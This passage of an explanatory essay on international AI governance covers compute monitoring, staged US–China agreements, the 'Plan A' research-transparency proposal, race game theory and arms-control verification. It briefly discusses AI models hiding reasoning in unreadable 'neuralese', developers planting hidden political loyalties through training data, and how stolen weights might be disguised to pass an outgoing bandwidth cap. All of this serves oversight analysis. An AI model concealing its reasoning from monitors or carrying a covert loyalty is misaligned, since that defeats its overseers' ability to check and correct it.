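Continuous monitoring is meant to show what the chips are doing, above all whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. Inspectors would at first need permanent physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could later do some of the monitoring, so that inspectors could visit less often. These mechanisms are at an early stage. In May 2025, MIRI's research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still listed as an open question how governments could monitor even the compute they know about.

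Countries would have to reveal more for monitoring than for any other duty. For any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the If Anyone Builds It draft would require a country to give the international agency all the training code, supervised access to the data, and copies of the model on request. The agency would therefore receive both algorithmic secrets and model weights. It would have to keep them confidential, but holding secrets from several rival countries would make it an obvious target for theft.

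### A staged agreement

Governments that distrust each other won't accept inspectors in their data centres at first, so Scher and colleagues sketch a path that begins with easier steps. They present it as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips, make limited declarations about them and fund research on verification.

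In the second stage, they set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of training runs and model releases above agreed thresholds. Once a year, they also exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations, but not its weights or algorithms. Other countries can join by filling in the same standard forms. At first this is voluntary, and they report little more than how many data centres and large models they have.

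The two countries don't start leading negotiations on binding limits until the third stage, when they also test ways to verify how chips are used. In the fourth stage, they put the full agreement into force. The world would then use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

Events in 2026 have not followed this order. The September incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but the two leaders have not issued the written declaration that belongs in the first. They have also not publicly mentioned giving notice of training runs, which would be the more informative step.

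The full agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the ban's limit in about seven hours. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would apply even to training that model again, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

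They also list many drawbacks. Countries would forgo useful AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Verification could leak secrets, and authoritarian governments could abuse the monitoring. Because the chips would still exist, a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. A secret state project or a country outside the agreement could also defeat it. They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

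Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries implemented it immediately, in late 2025. Based on their own numbers, that already seems less certain. If the threefold yearly gain has continued since DeepSeek-R1 came out, a developer could now match that model with about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is below the banned level. To stop further gains, they would restrict research into better training methods, and check compliance partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do such research. That would be far more intrusive than any of the six reporting duties.

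Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also expects progress to continue under a limit on compute alone and asks how such an agreement should end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey states conditions for ending the treaty altogether. Finke suggests a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume.

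The two proposals differ on how easily a country could leave. Finke would require four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build and members may need to respond to an outsider who is catching up. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Finke's version would be easier for governments to accept but would give the remaining members much less warning.

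### Countries with hardly any AI chips

Countries with few chips would have little to declare, but joining would still take work. A government whose only cluster was three eight-chip servers at a university would have the same duties as one with many data centres. The If Anyone Builds It draft would give each government 120 days to find all such clusters and move them to declared sites that inspectors could reach. A country with none would still have to watch chip sales to make sure nobody assembled one, enforce the limits on training and research, and pay a share of the agency's budget.

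In return, Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Their second stage also includes pooled resources, so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for their own programme. They don't say how much anyone would get, but they are clearer about the penalties for staying out. Members would stop selling AI chips to outsiders, and could respond to a serious attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. A government that has never owned a large cluster might reasonably sign just to keep its access to chips.

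Under Scher and colleagues' version, countries outside the executive council could send it recommendations but would have little say over the rules. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and the council could admit others and amend the agreement by consensus among its members. The If Anyone Builds It draft gives five of fifteen council seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and fills the other ten by election, with seats for every region. Each member country would also have one vote in a yearly conference that sets overall policy.

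Even so, most members would learn very little about frontier AI from that treaty. The agency would keep declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would have to inform every member. The United States and China could gain assurance about each other, but a country like Kenya would learn only that the agency had found no violation, not what anyone was building.

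## What would happen if nearly all AI research had to be public?

*AI 2040*, a competing proposal that the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, would let anyone in Kenya read almost all frontier research, whereas the If Anyone Builds It draft would give Kenya very little information about it. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and it has not been put into practice.

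In the story, the two governments make a deal in 2029. They declare their chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause all new training, and most other countries join within a year. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles: slow down whenever safety requires it, make almost all research public, spread AI broadly, and keep progress reversible (summarised in Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, developers stop making it more capable until they know how to go further safely.

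### Four ways to handle research secrets

Any arrangement for sharing research under Plan A has to meet three requirements. The United States and China must each be able to check how the other uses its compute without relying on trust. Model weights must be safe from theft, even by a hostile state. And the public must keep its access to frontier models, because people learn much more from using a model than from reading its test results.

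The AI Futures Project compares four arrangements that it thinks could meet these requirements. The last column gives the project's guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak.

| Arrangement | What outsiders learn | New training runs? | Progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone can read nearly all code, documentation and experiments | Yes | About 67% |
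| Filtered transparency | American and Chinese auditors see enough to verify the deal, and the public gets redacted reports | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors must stay on site and cannot send information out | Yes | About 14% |
| Halt | Declarations and inspections show that nobody is doing large-scale AI research | No | No new progress to leak |

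Under filtered transparency, most leaks would come from researchers who leave the site and remember its methods. Algorithmic security prevents this by not letting them leave. But then everyone outside has to trust the few auditors inside, because the auditors can't report enough for anyone else to oversee the work. The halt resembles MIRI's agreement.

The percentages are very rough, and the team says it lacks security expertise. Taken at face value, they suggest that publication would give away less than one might expect. Almost half of all progress would already leak under filtered transparency, and publishing nearly everything would add 20 percentage points. About a third still wouldn't leak, because some progress consists of huge datasets or of methods that only work with a great deal of compute. But the estimates don't cover how quickly methods leak. A covert project would gain much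 more from reading a method on the day of its discovery than from stealing it two years later.

### How the design would work

Plan A would put inference and research in separate data centres. Inference data centres would run approved models for customers. Anyone could send in a request, but only verified model outputs could come out. Research data centres would handle training and experiments. Companies would still own them, but several would share each campus, and American and Chinese monitors would make sure every company logs its work. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that countries such as Singapore and Switzerland might send inspectors too.

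Each research campus would keep its information in three places:

- A closed store holds the model weights, a model's internal activity, some of the training data and some training settings. Nobody can look at these directly, including the company's own researchers.
- An open internal store holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AI models write down as they work. People can read it directly only if they are on site.
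- A public record shows everything that goes into or out of the campus. Anyone can ask for an item from the open internal store, or have an AI search the store and write a report, and the answer then joins the public record.

All these answers have to share an outgoing connection limited to about one megabyte a second, and an auction decides who gets to use it. Code and reports are small enough to get through easily, while weights take longer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte:

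10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

So the cap would delay a thief who controlled the whole connection by less than two weeks. Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the scenario, claims in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that stealing the weights over the network would take decades. For a one-terabyte model, this is true only if the thief can use just a thousandth or so of the connection, which would lengthen the transfer from 11.6 days to almost 32 years.

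The design therefore relies on other protections. A thief would have to outbid everyone else for bandwidth and, because all outgoing data becomes public, disguise the weights as ordinary reports. Such disguises are possible, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked the team to estimate how much data someone could hide this way. Guards would search people for storage devices as they come and go. Finished weights also have to reach the inference data centres by a much faster route that is exempt from the cap, and that route would need at least as much protection as the slow connection.

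### What publication is supposed to achieve

Today, officials who want to regulate frontier AI mostly have to consult experts at the companies they are regulating, because few others have seen the latest evidence. Under Plan A, anyone could examine a company's safety case, its structured argument that a model is safe enough. Competitors would have the expertise and a motive to expose reckless work. Outside researchers could also buy compute on a research campus and run experiments on the newest models, even before training finishes.

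Cotra, who wrote *Total research transparency would be nice*, supports this with her experience of METR's Frontier Risk Report. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify each of its fixed questions as relevant to misalignment. It could ask whether models think in "neuralese" (internal numbers that people can't read) instead of words, and all four companies said theirs didn't. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

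Secrecy also slowed METR's thinking, because for months only a small group there could discuss all the material. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised many new considerations. With total research transparency, outsiders could discuss the evidence from the first day. It would be almost trivial to check whether companies follow a rule, and regulators wouldn't have to spell out every borderline case in advance. Cotra's experience is good evidence that evaluators need broader access, but weaker evidence that everyone else does, since a few hundred experts with full access might have noticed most of what METR's small group missed.

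Publication is also meant to weaken the race between companies. Neuralese might make models more capable, but it would make them harder to monitor, so many researchers would prefer that nobody use it. Each company still has a reason to explore it in case a competitor develops it first. If they all had to publish their research, a company could see that its competitors weren't working on neuralese, and it would have to share any advantage it gained from developing it.

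The third expected gain is that developers could no longer hide loyalties in their models. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare the example of a chatbot with 100 million American users that quietly promotes its owner's political views. If every training step were on record, people could trace the bias to its source. Even a government would struggle to order such a bias in secret, unless the US and China agreed to conceal it together. However, the closed store would contain a good deal of the training data, which a developer can use to plant a loyalty. Since nobody could read that data directly, someone would need a reliable automated way to check it.

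### Would other countries catch up?

Plan A also predicts that publication would spread power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that having a few Chinese companies trailing the American leaders does little to reassure a country like India. India could plausibly catch up once the methods were public, since it already has engineers and data centres.

A country without compute would benefit much less from public research. Suppose the university with three eight-chip servers from the earlier example has the complete recipe for a model that 100,000 chips can train in 100 days. With its 24 similar chips, it would need more than 1,100 years. Better methods could shorten this, but Plan A aims to slow down new methods and get most progress from larger training runs, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw an algorithm once it has spread. This makes sense for safety, but progress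 would then depend less on knowledge every country could read and more on chips that few countries own.

The plan's own argument that cheating would fail also supports this. It considers a covert Chinese project with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips and access to nearly all the published methods. By the plan's estimate, the project would still need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, because it would have only a small fraction of the world's computing power, which would equal about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. If 500,000 chips are too few for a covert project to pull ahead, a country with a few thousand can't expect to catch up by reading published research. The pause in 2035 would at least keep the leaders from moving further ahead while latecomers try to catch up.

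They could also rent compute, since Plan A lets anyone buy it on a research campus and work with the same access as the companies' own staff. A Kenyan team could then do frontier research without owning a chip. But it would have to bid against some of the world's richest companies, and the weights of any model it trained would remain in data centres that other governments monitor. The bandwidth auction also favours the rich, although everyone can read the results for free afterwards.

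According to Hamamoto, the scenario gives the United States 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20%, and all other countries 45%. Most of that last share goes to nuclear powers and to countries that have data centres or make chips. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. He considers even this a nice gesture rather than a necessity. He stresses that these are his own views, but they are consistent with the scenario's division of hardware.

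The scenario divides the income even less equally. Fees on compute and robots pay every American adult $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. People elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The scenario presents this gap as a concession to political reality, without claiming that it is fair. Since $9,000 is still far more than the average income in the poorest countries today, the payments could transform people's lives there, but they would give those countries' governments hardly any power over AI.

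These governments would still gain something from publication. Even without its own data centre, a ministry that relies on a foreign model could find out how the developer trained it and what outside researchers think of its safety.

### Objections and replies

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that newly published techniques could make existing open-weight models much more dangerous. Another feared that someone would publish a method for building superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearance, as governments do with nuclear weapons. Plan A's main defence is to prevent dangerous methods from being developed at all. A third commenter argued that secrecy would fail anyway if the American and Chinese governments both knew the method, because each could use it without telling the other. That is a good reason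 not to rely on the two governments, but secrecy might still keep the method from terrorists and criminals for a while.

Regulators may also recognise the danger too late. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 on continual learning, which lets models pick up new skills while in use. Researchers worldwide notice immediately. American regulators want to ban the technique, partly because it would greatly help covert projects, but by the time they get the ban, those projects have had a chance to read the results. One commenter concluded that governments should prefer plans they can amend later, since publication is permanent. Plan A's arrangements for data centres can be reversed, but the plan explicitly gives up on keeping algorithms secret, so the objection still applies.

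The same episode shows how the countries would settle a dispute. Chinese regulators think continual learning is fine, so the American president calls Xi. They threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States bans it too. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should give countries a procedure for settling disputes, as the World Trade Organization's rules are meant to. Plan A instead places new data centres where the rival power can destroy them if the deal collapses, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. The essay argues that this leaves unclear what the two countries should do, short of destroying data centres, if shouting fails.

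A member of the team behind the plan replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better idea, and still considered the plan an improvement on the present. It probably is, but leaders also have to be willing to sign it, and according to the essay, the missing procedure would put them off. Small countries have even more reason to want a procedure, because in the scenario countries ban what a majority considers unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout", and a country without chips would have very little clout.

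Other critics doubt that publication would slow the race much, because a company can still profit from using its discovery before others copy it, and many researchers want to publish for the recognition. A commenter reported that Romeo Dean, who led the plan's work on verification, found the second point compelling and accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Someone else worried instead that companies would invest too little in research their competitors can copy, which the team regards as a benefit.

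If the system depends mostly on regulation, regulators need to be able to handle the workload. A rule that companies must publish their research requires someone to decide when a publication is complete enough. One commenter imagined an Indian company that describes a new training technique too vaguely for others to reproduce. The American regulator has 200 employees, who are already busy with complaints about European bias, Brazilian persuasion and a data centre in the ocean that harms fish. Before it can act, companies in Europe and the United States have copied something similar. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than half and would rather control chips, because they are physical objects.

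Plan A itself raises another problem. A company that can't keep embarrassing results private may avoid the tests that would produce them and do safety work mainly for show. The right to buy compute would partly solve this, because outsiders could run those tests on the same models. But they would need enough money and would have to think of the tests without the company's help.

Finally, the plan promises customers privacy even though research would be public, but according to the essay, it may not keep that promise. The plan would guarantee deletion of users' data on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee. It would also ban new advanced open-weight models. Companies and governments can now run such models on their own servers, so the ban would remove one of the few ways a country with little compute can use AI without foreign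 supervision. The author who replied said the plan would still work without the ban and with much more private use, and argued that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a halt.

### How likely is it?

Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. In a supplement that Hamamoto cites, five of them individually estimated that chance at 3–15%, and the chance of a nearly full-speed race at 25–50%. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

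The leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose making nearly all AI research public, as the team acknowledges. China might not see the need for it either. According to the critical essay, the American lead is about eight months, and a rising power would be unlikely to accept such an invasive deal to avoid falling behind. There has been some support inside the industry for pacing AI development, which would not require anyone to publish their research. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to do this, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the request.

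Cotra expects the world will most likely have to settle for outside auditing. She is especially keen on embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company. She thinks this could achieve a lot, but that anything short of full research transparency would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems are trustworthy.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regrets making the scenario wait for a deal with China and now thinks serious American regulation should come first. On 30 September he asked a Senate subcommittee for much more transparency, and for leading companies to cut the share of compute they use for AI research from about half to around 10%. Congress could require both without China's consent. What other countries learned would depend on whether companies had to publish the information or only report it to Washington.

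## Can openness between rivals make AI development more dangerous?

Plan A assumes that developers will race less once they can see each other's work. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, gives some reason to worry that they will race more. A developer that sees a rival close behind may cut back on safety to stay ahead, and the rival may do the same to catch up.

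### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of such a race, which later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%.

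A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 point to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10.

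Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what teams know. At a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice. In the table, n is the number of teams, x is the winner's capability, and Δ is its capability lead over the second-best team. Safety can't go above 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
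| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 |
| Only its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1, otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, otherwise that plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

The formula for complete ignorance is the easiest to derive. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

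Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, with µ = 2. If neither team knows either capability, both keep full safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half of that, so the stronger team wins with a safety of 0.75 and a 25% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team drops all its precautions and scores 1.3. To stay ahead, the leader must then limit its safety to its lead of 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%.

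Now suppose the weaker team's capability is 0.4. With private information the risk is still 25%, because the stronger team doesn't know how far ahead it is. With public information the stronger team knows it will win even if it takes every precaution, so the risk falls to zero. Knowing a rival's capability therefore raises the risk when the teams are close and lowers it when they are far apart. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the results below.

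| Setting | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but it is no longer an option. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably write that AI researchers didn't know what their resources would achieve. Today's leading companies have a much better idea. The remaining choice is between private and public information. Either can be safer, and the difference in risk between them is smaller.

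In these examples, reducing enmity lowers the risk more than secrecy does. With µ = 2, halving enmity cuts the risk by almost half whether or not capabilities are public. A country has less to lose from a rival's success if it expects a share of the benefits, so benefit sharing could make a race safer. Adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous, except when information is private and capability matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win against many others. This weakens the case for having more countries build frontier AI independently.

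### When luck matters

In that model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where its lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m = 1 and 98% of the time if m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

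Luck generally makes the race safer, because a state gains less by cutting corners. It also means that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information becomes the riskier of the two at around m = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. At lower values of m, close rivals have little reason to undercut each other, while a weak state that can't see its rival may still gamble.

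The paper illustrates this with historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet figures might have prevented this buildup. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the United States sped up a satellite programme it had neglected, and South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

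These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because there is only one case for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (public or private). The missile case also supports verifying what rivals disclose, because Khrushchev's boast was false.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure is safer early in a race, when nobody knows what will work, and secrecy is safer near the end. They put AI in the early stage, partly because experts surveyed at the time expected human-level AI to be decades away. That assumption looks much weaker now. AI companies can predict fairly well what they will gain from more compute, which suggests a decisive race, where the leader is likely to win, although they also overtake each other often.

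In another extension, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. Both states then take more risks, because neither gets the full benefit of its own caution. This assumption fits frontier AI, since companies that fall behind still train and release powerful models.

### When rivals can respond to each other

States and companies in these models choose their level of safety once, but real developers can watch each other for years and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. There is no risk of disaster as long as neither firm gets ahead of safety research. Once one does, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. The firms can race, or they can "pace" themselves by moving only as fast as safety research does.

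Self-interested firms can't keep up joint pacing if the danger is low enough, no matter how much they see of each other's work. If the danger is high enough, they can keep it up even when new models stay hidden for a long time. Between those levels, pacing lasts only if each firm would notice soon enough that the other had started racing.

An example using their formulas shows how secrecy can turn cheating from a loss into a gain, though the inputs are arbitrary. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the firm discounts future profits at a rate of 3. Safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and disasters arrive at a rate of 0.75 once a firm gets ahead of it. If both firms keep pace with safety research forever, each can expect discounted profits worth 0.40 times its starting profits. If one firm races and its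 rival notices immediately, both race and each can expect 0.36. If the rival never notices, the firm that races can expect 0.44.

Transparency helps here because a firm that sees a rival cheat can punish it by racing too. Knowing that a rival is close is dangerous if a firm can respond only by cutting corners, as in the earlier warning, but it helps firms that are trying to hold each other to a slower pace.

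Even a safety warning may speed up a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic told defenders to fix their software and also revealed to competitors what it had built. No public evidence shows that this changed OpenAI's plans. But Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

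In Ding's model, a lab that has proof of a danger decides whether to publish it. If it does, defenders reduce the risk of an accident, but a rival may infer that the lab is ahead and accelerate. Labs with a valuable lead lose the most if this happens, so they publish less often. In one numerical example, 18% of advanced labs with such proof publish it, compared with 28% of other labs. The rival accelerates after 61% of warnings, but the warnings still make an accident slightly less likely overall. If labs receive a much larger reward for publishing, the rival accelerates after every warning and the warnings become harmful overall.

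Adding a confidential channel to defenders works better. With the original reward, the rival accelerates after only 8% of public warnings, and risk falls by more than six times as much. Ding chose these inputs for illustration, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in practice.

A confidential channel also has to exclude the rival. Anthropic could warn Britain's AI Security Institute through such a channel. Warning China through the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing would be harder, because the Chinese government, which has networks to protect, also wants Chinese developers to catch up.

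### How much openness an agreement needs

Rivals that agree to slow down have to check on each other, which creates a different danger, that one side may exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though both sides would save money. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another could monitor it. Monitoring has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating. But it can't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to use the information to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement.

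An agreement must make the probability of detecting a violation high enough to deter cheating but low enough to keep the monitored state secure. If the minimum needed for deterrence is higher than the maximum that is safe, no agreement will work, even if both states would prefer one to an arms race. The minimum rises if a state can arm quickly or would gain a lot of power by doing so. The maximum falls if inspectors would come across other secrets at the same site.

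Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had no weapons of mass destruction after the mid-1990s but still obstructed inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict between transparency and security, inspections could have prevented the 2003 war. That is a strong claim about a war with several causes, but there is good evidence that Saddam feared the inspections.

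Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections. Britain worried that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to check compliance with their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles while limiting what inspectors could learn. The US first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but settled for narrower inspections after its officials realised that they couldn't accept such visits themselves. At one factory, inspectors used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

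Some features of data centres should make an agreement easier. The largest are hard to hide, and private companies own many of them, so inspectors wouldn't usually have to enter a military base. But the same chips can train a model, serve customers or support an army. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the resulting dilemma for states, which want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

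Inspections can also spread AI capabilities more easily than missile capabilities. An inspector who learns a training method can take it home to a company that already has the chips to use it, but someone who learns how a missile works still needs a factory to build one. Verifiers should therefore check whether a country is complying while learning as little as possible about what it can build.

| What a verifier wants to know | Enough to show compliance | Would reveal capability |
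|---|---|---|
| Does the site have the declared number of chips? | A count by inspectors | The network design and the work of other customers |
| Is anyone training a model above the agreed limit? | A yes-or-no signal from a sealed device | Training code, data and settings |
| Is the site running only approved models? | A match with a digital fingerprint of the approved weights | The weights |
| Did a model pass an agreed safety test? | Pass or fail, from an evaluator both sides trust | Detailed results and working attacks |

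The separation is never complete, because a rival can learn even from a chip count how much a country could do. A government with fewer chips than others believe might be as reluctant to reveal the number as Britain was to show its supplies. A device that reliably gives the yes-or-no signal would be the closest equivalent to the missile sensor, but this kind of monitoring is still at an early stage.

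Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could see everything and report only whether a state complies. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations honestly and to keep spies out. The inspections in Iraq failed to keep spies out.

### What rivals share

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom concludes that whether developers should share information depends on the kind of information.

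Publishing methods and source code spreads useful technology, which Bostrom expects to be good in the short run. Near the end of a race, however, publishing lets followers close in on the leader. A leader may need six months to add and test a way of controlling its AI, or may have to run a safe version that is much slower than an unsafe one. A large lead gives it time to do either. In the two-team example, shrinking the lead from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the risk from 40% to 80%.

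Developers could publish their methods now and stop later, when the danger is greater. But then nobody could rely on their openness as a promise to share advanced AI. Publishing methods also makes compute more important, so influence would tend to go to those who already have wealth and power.

Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. This condition can be hard to meet. Training models on human feedback, for example, makes them easier to steer but also much more useful, so a company that shares an improvement to this method helps its competitors build better products.

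Openness about capabilities gives governments and the public time to prepare, but it may also intensify the race. Bostrom points out that openness could make a government more likely to take over a leading project, because officials would know when to step in.

It is much less risky for developers to be open about their goals and how they make decisions. If this openness convinces rivals that they would also benefit from the winner's success, they have less reason to cut corners. A promise alone probably won't convince them, so Bostrom suggests arrangements such as joint research ventures or owning shares in each other's companies.

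### What the models leave out

Both race models treat capability as fixed. In them, disclosure can reveal who is ahead, but nobody can copy a rival's methods. If copying were possible, the warning about openness would be stronger for methods that make AI more capable and weaker for methods that make safety easier to achieve.

They also leave out binding agreements, which makes disclosure look worse than it is, because rivals need information to make and enforce a deal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement requires. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact might suit a country that wants the benefits of AI more than it wants to build a frontier model.

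Most countries aren't in the race. Kenya, for example, has no frontier project on which it could cut safety after seeing an American test result, so telling its government about a dangerous model adds to the race only if the information reaches a competitor. The race models also leave out the value of the preparations Kenya could make. For countries like this, the warning applies mainly to leaks. It is more serious for countries that could soon reach the frontier. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the same centre, finds that a laggard with little capability usually holds off on a risky technology until it catches up, as long as the rivals aren't too hostile.

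Companies do most of the racing in AI, and they already know a good deal about each other. They test competitors' products, hire their staff and read their papers, so they may learn little from a required report on capabilities. Their governments can also punish them for neglecting safety. Both points weaken the warning that openness can make AI development more dangerous. But a company doesn't pay for all the harm that a disaster would do to others, so it has more reason to take risks than a government that cares about its whole population would have.

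The race models already include the danger to the builder, since a disaster leaves every team with nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that self-interest could lead countries to stop developing superintelligence. But the older models don't account for the fact that builders may misjudge the danger. If builders think their AI is safer than it is, they will take more risks than the models predict, and outsiders can correct them only if they see the evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's August report is one example of such outside review.

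## How unequal is access to computing power and expertise?

Most countries are not competing to develop AI because they lack the chips and specialists to do so. The most widely quoted measure of the gap in computing power comes from a list of the 500 largest known clusters of AI chips. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power on the list, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. But the list covers only a small part of the world's chips, and newer data suggest that the gap is smaller, though still very large.

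### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, compiled the list. Its researchers searched the web for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" and used a language model to extract cluster names from the results. They then looked up each cluster's location, owner and chips by hand. When nobody had reported a cluster's performance, they calculated it by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each one.

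The compilers estimate that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster capacity as of March 2025. They think the split between countries is still broadly right, but nobody can check that against the clusters they missed. They also searched for English phrases, which favours owners who want publicity in English. The Chinese figures are especially doubtful. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyses the same data, China's share doubled to about 40% between 2019 and early 2022 and then fell to 15%, though the rise may only reflect patchy data. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

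About 350 million people live in the United States, and about 6.5 billion live outside both leading countries. The difference in compute per head is therefore:

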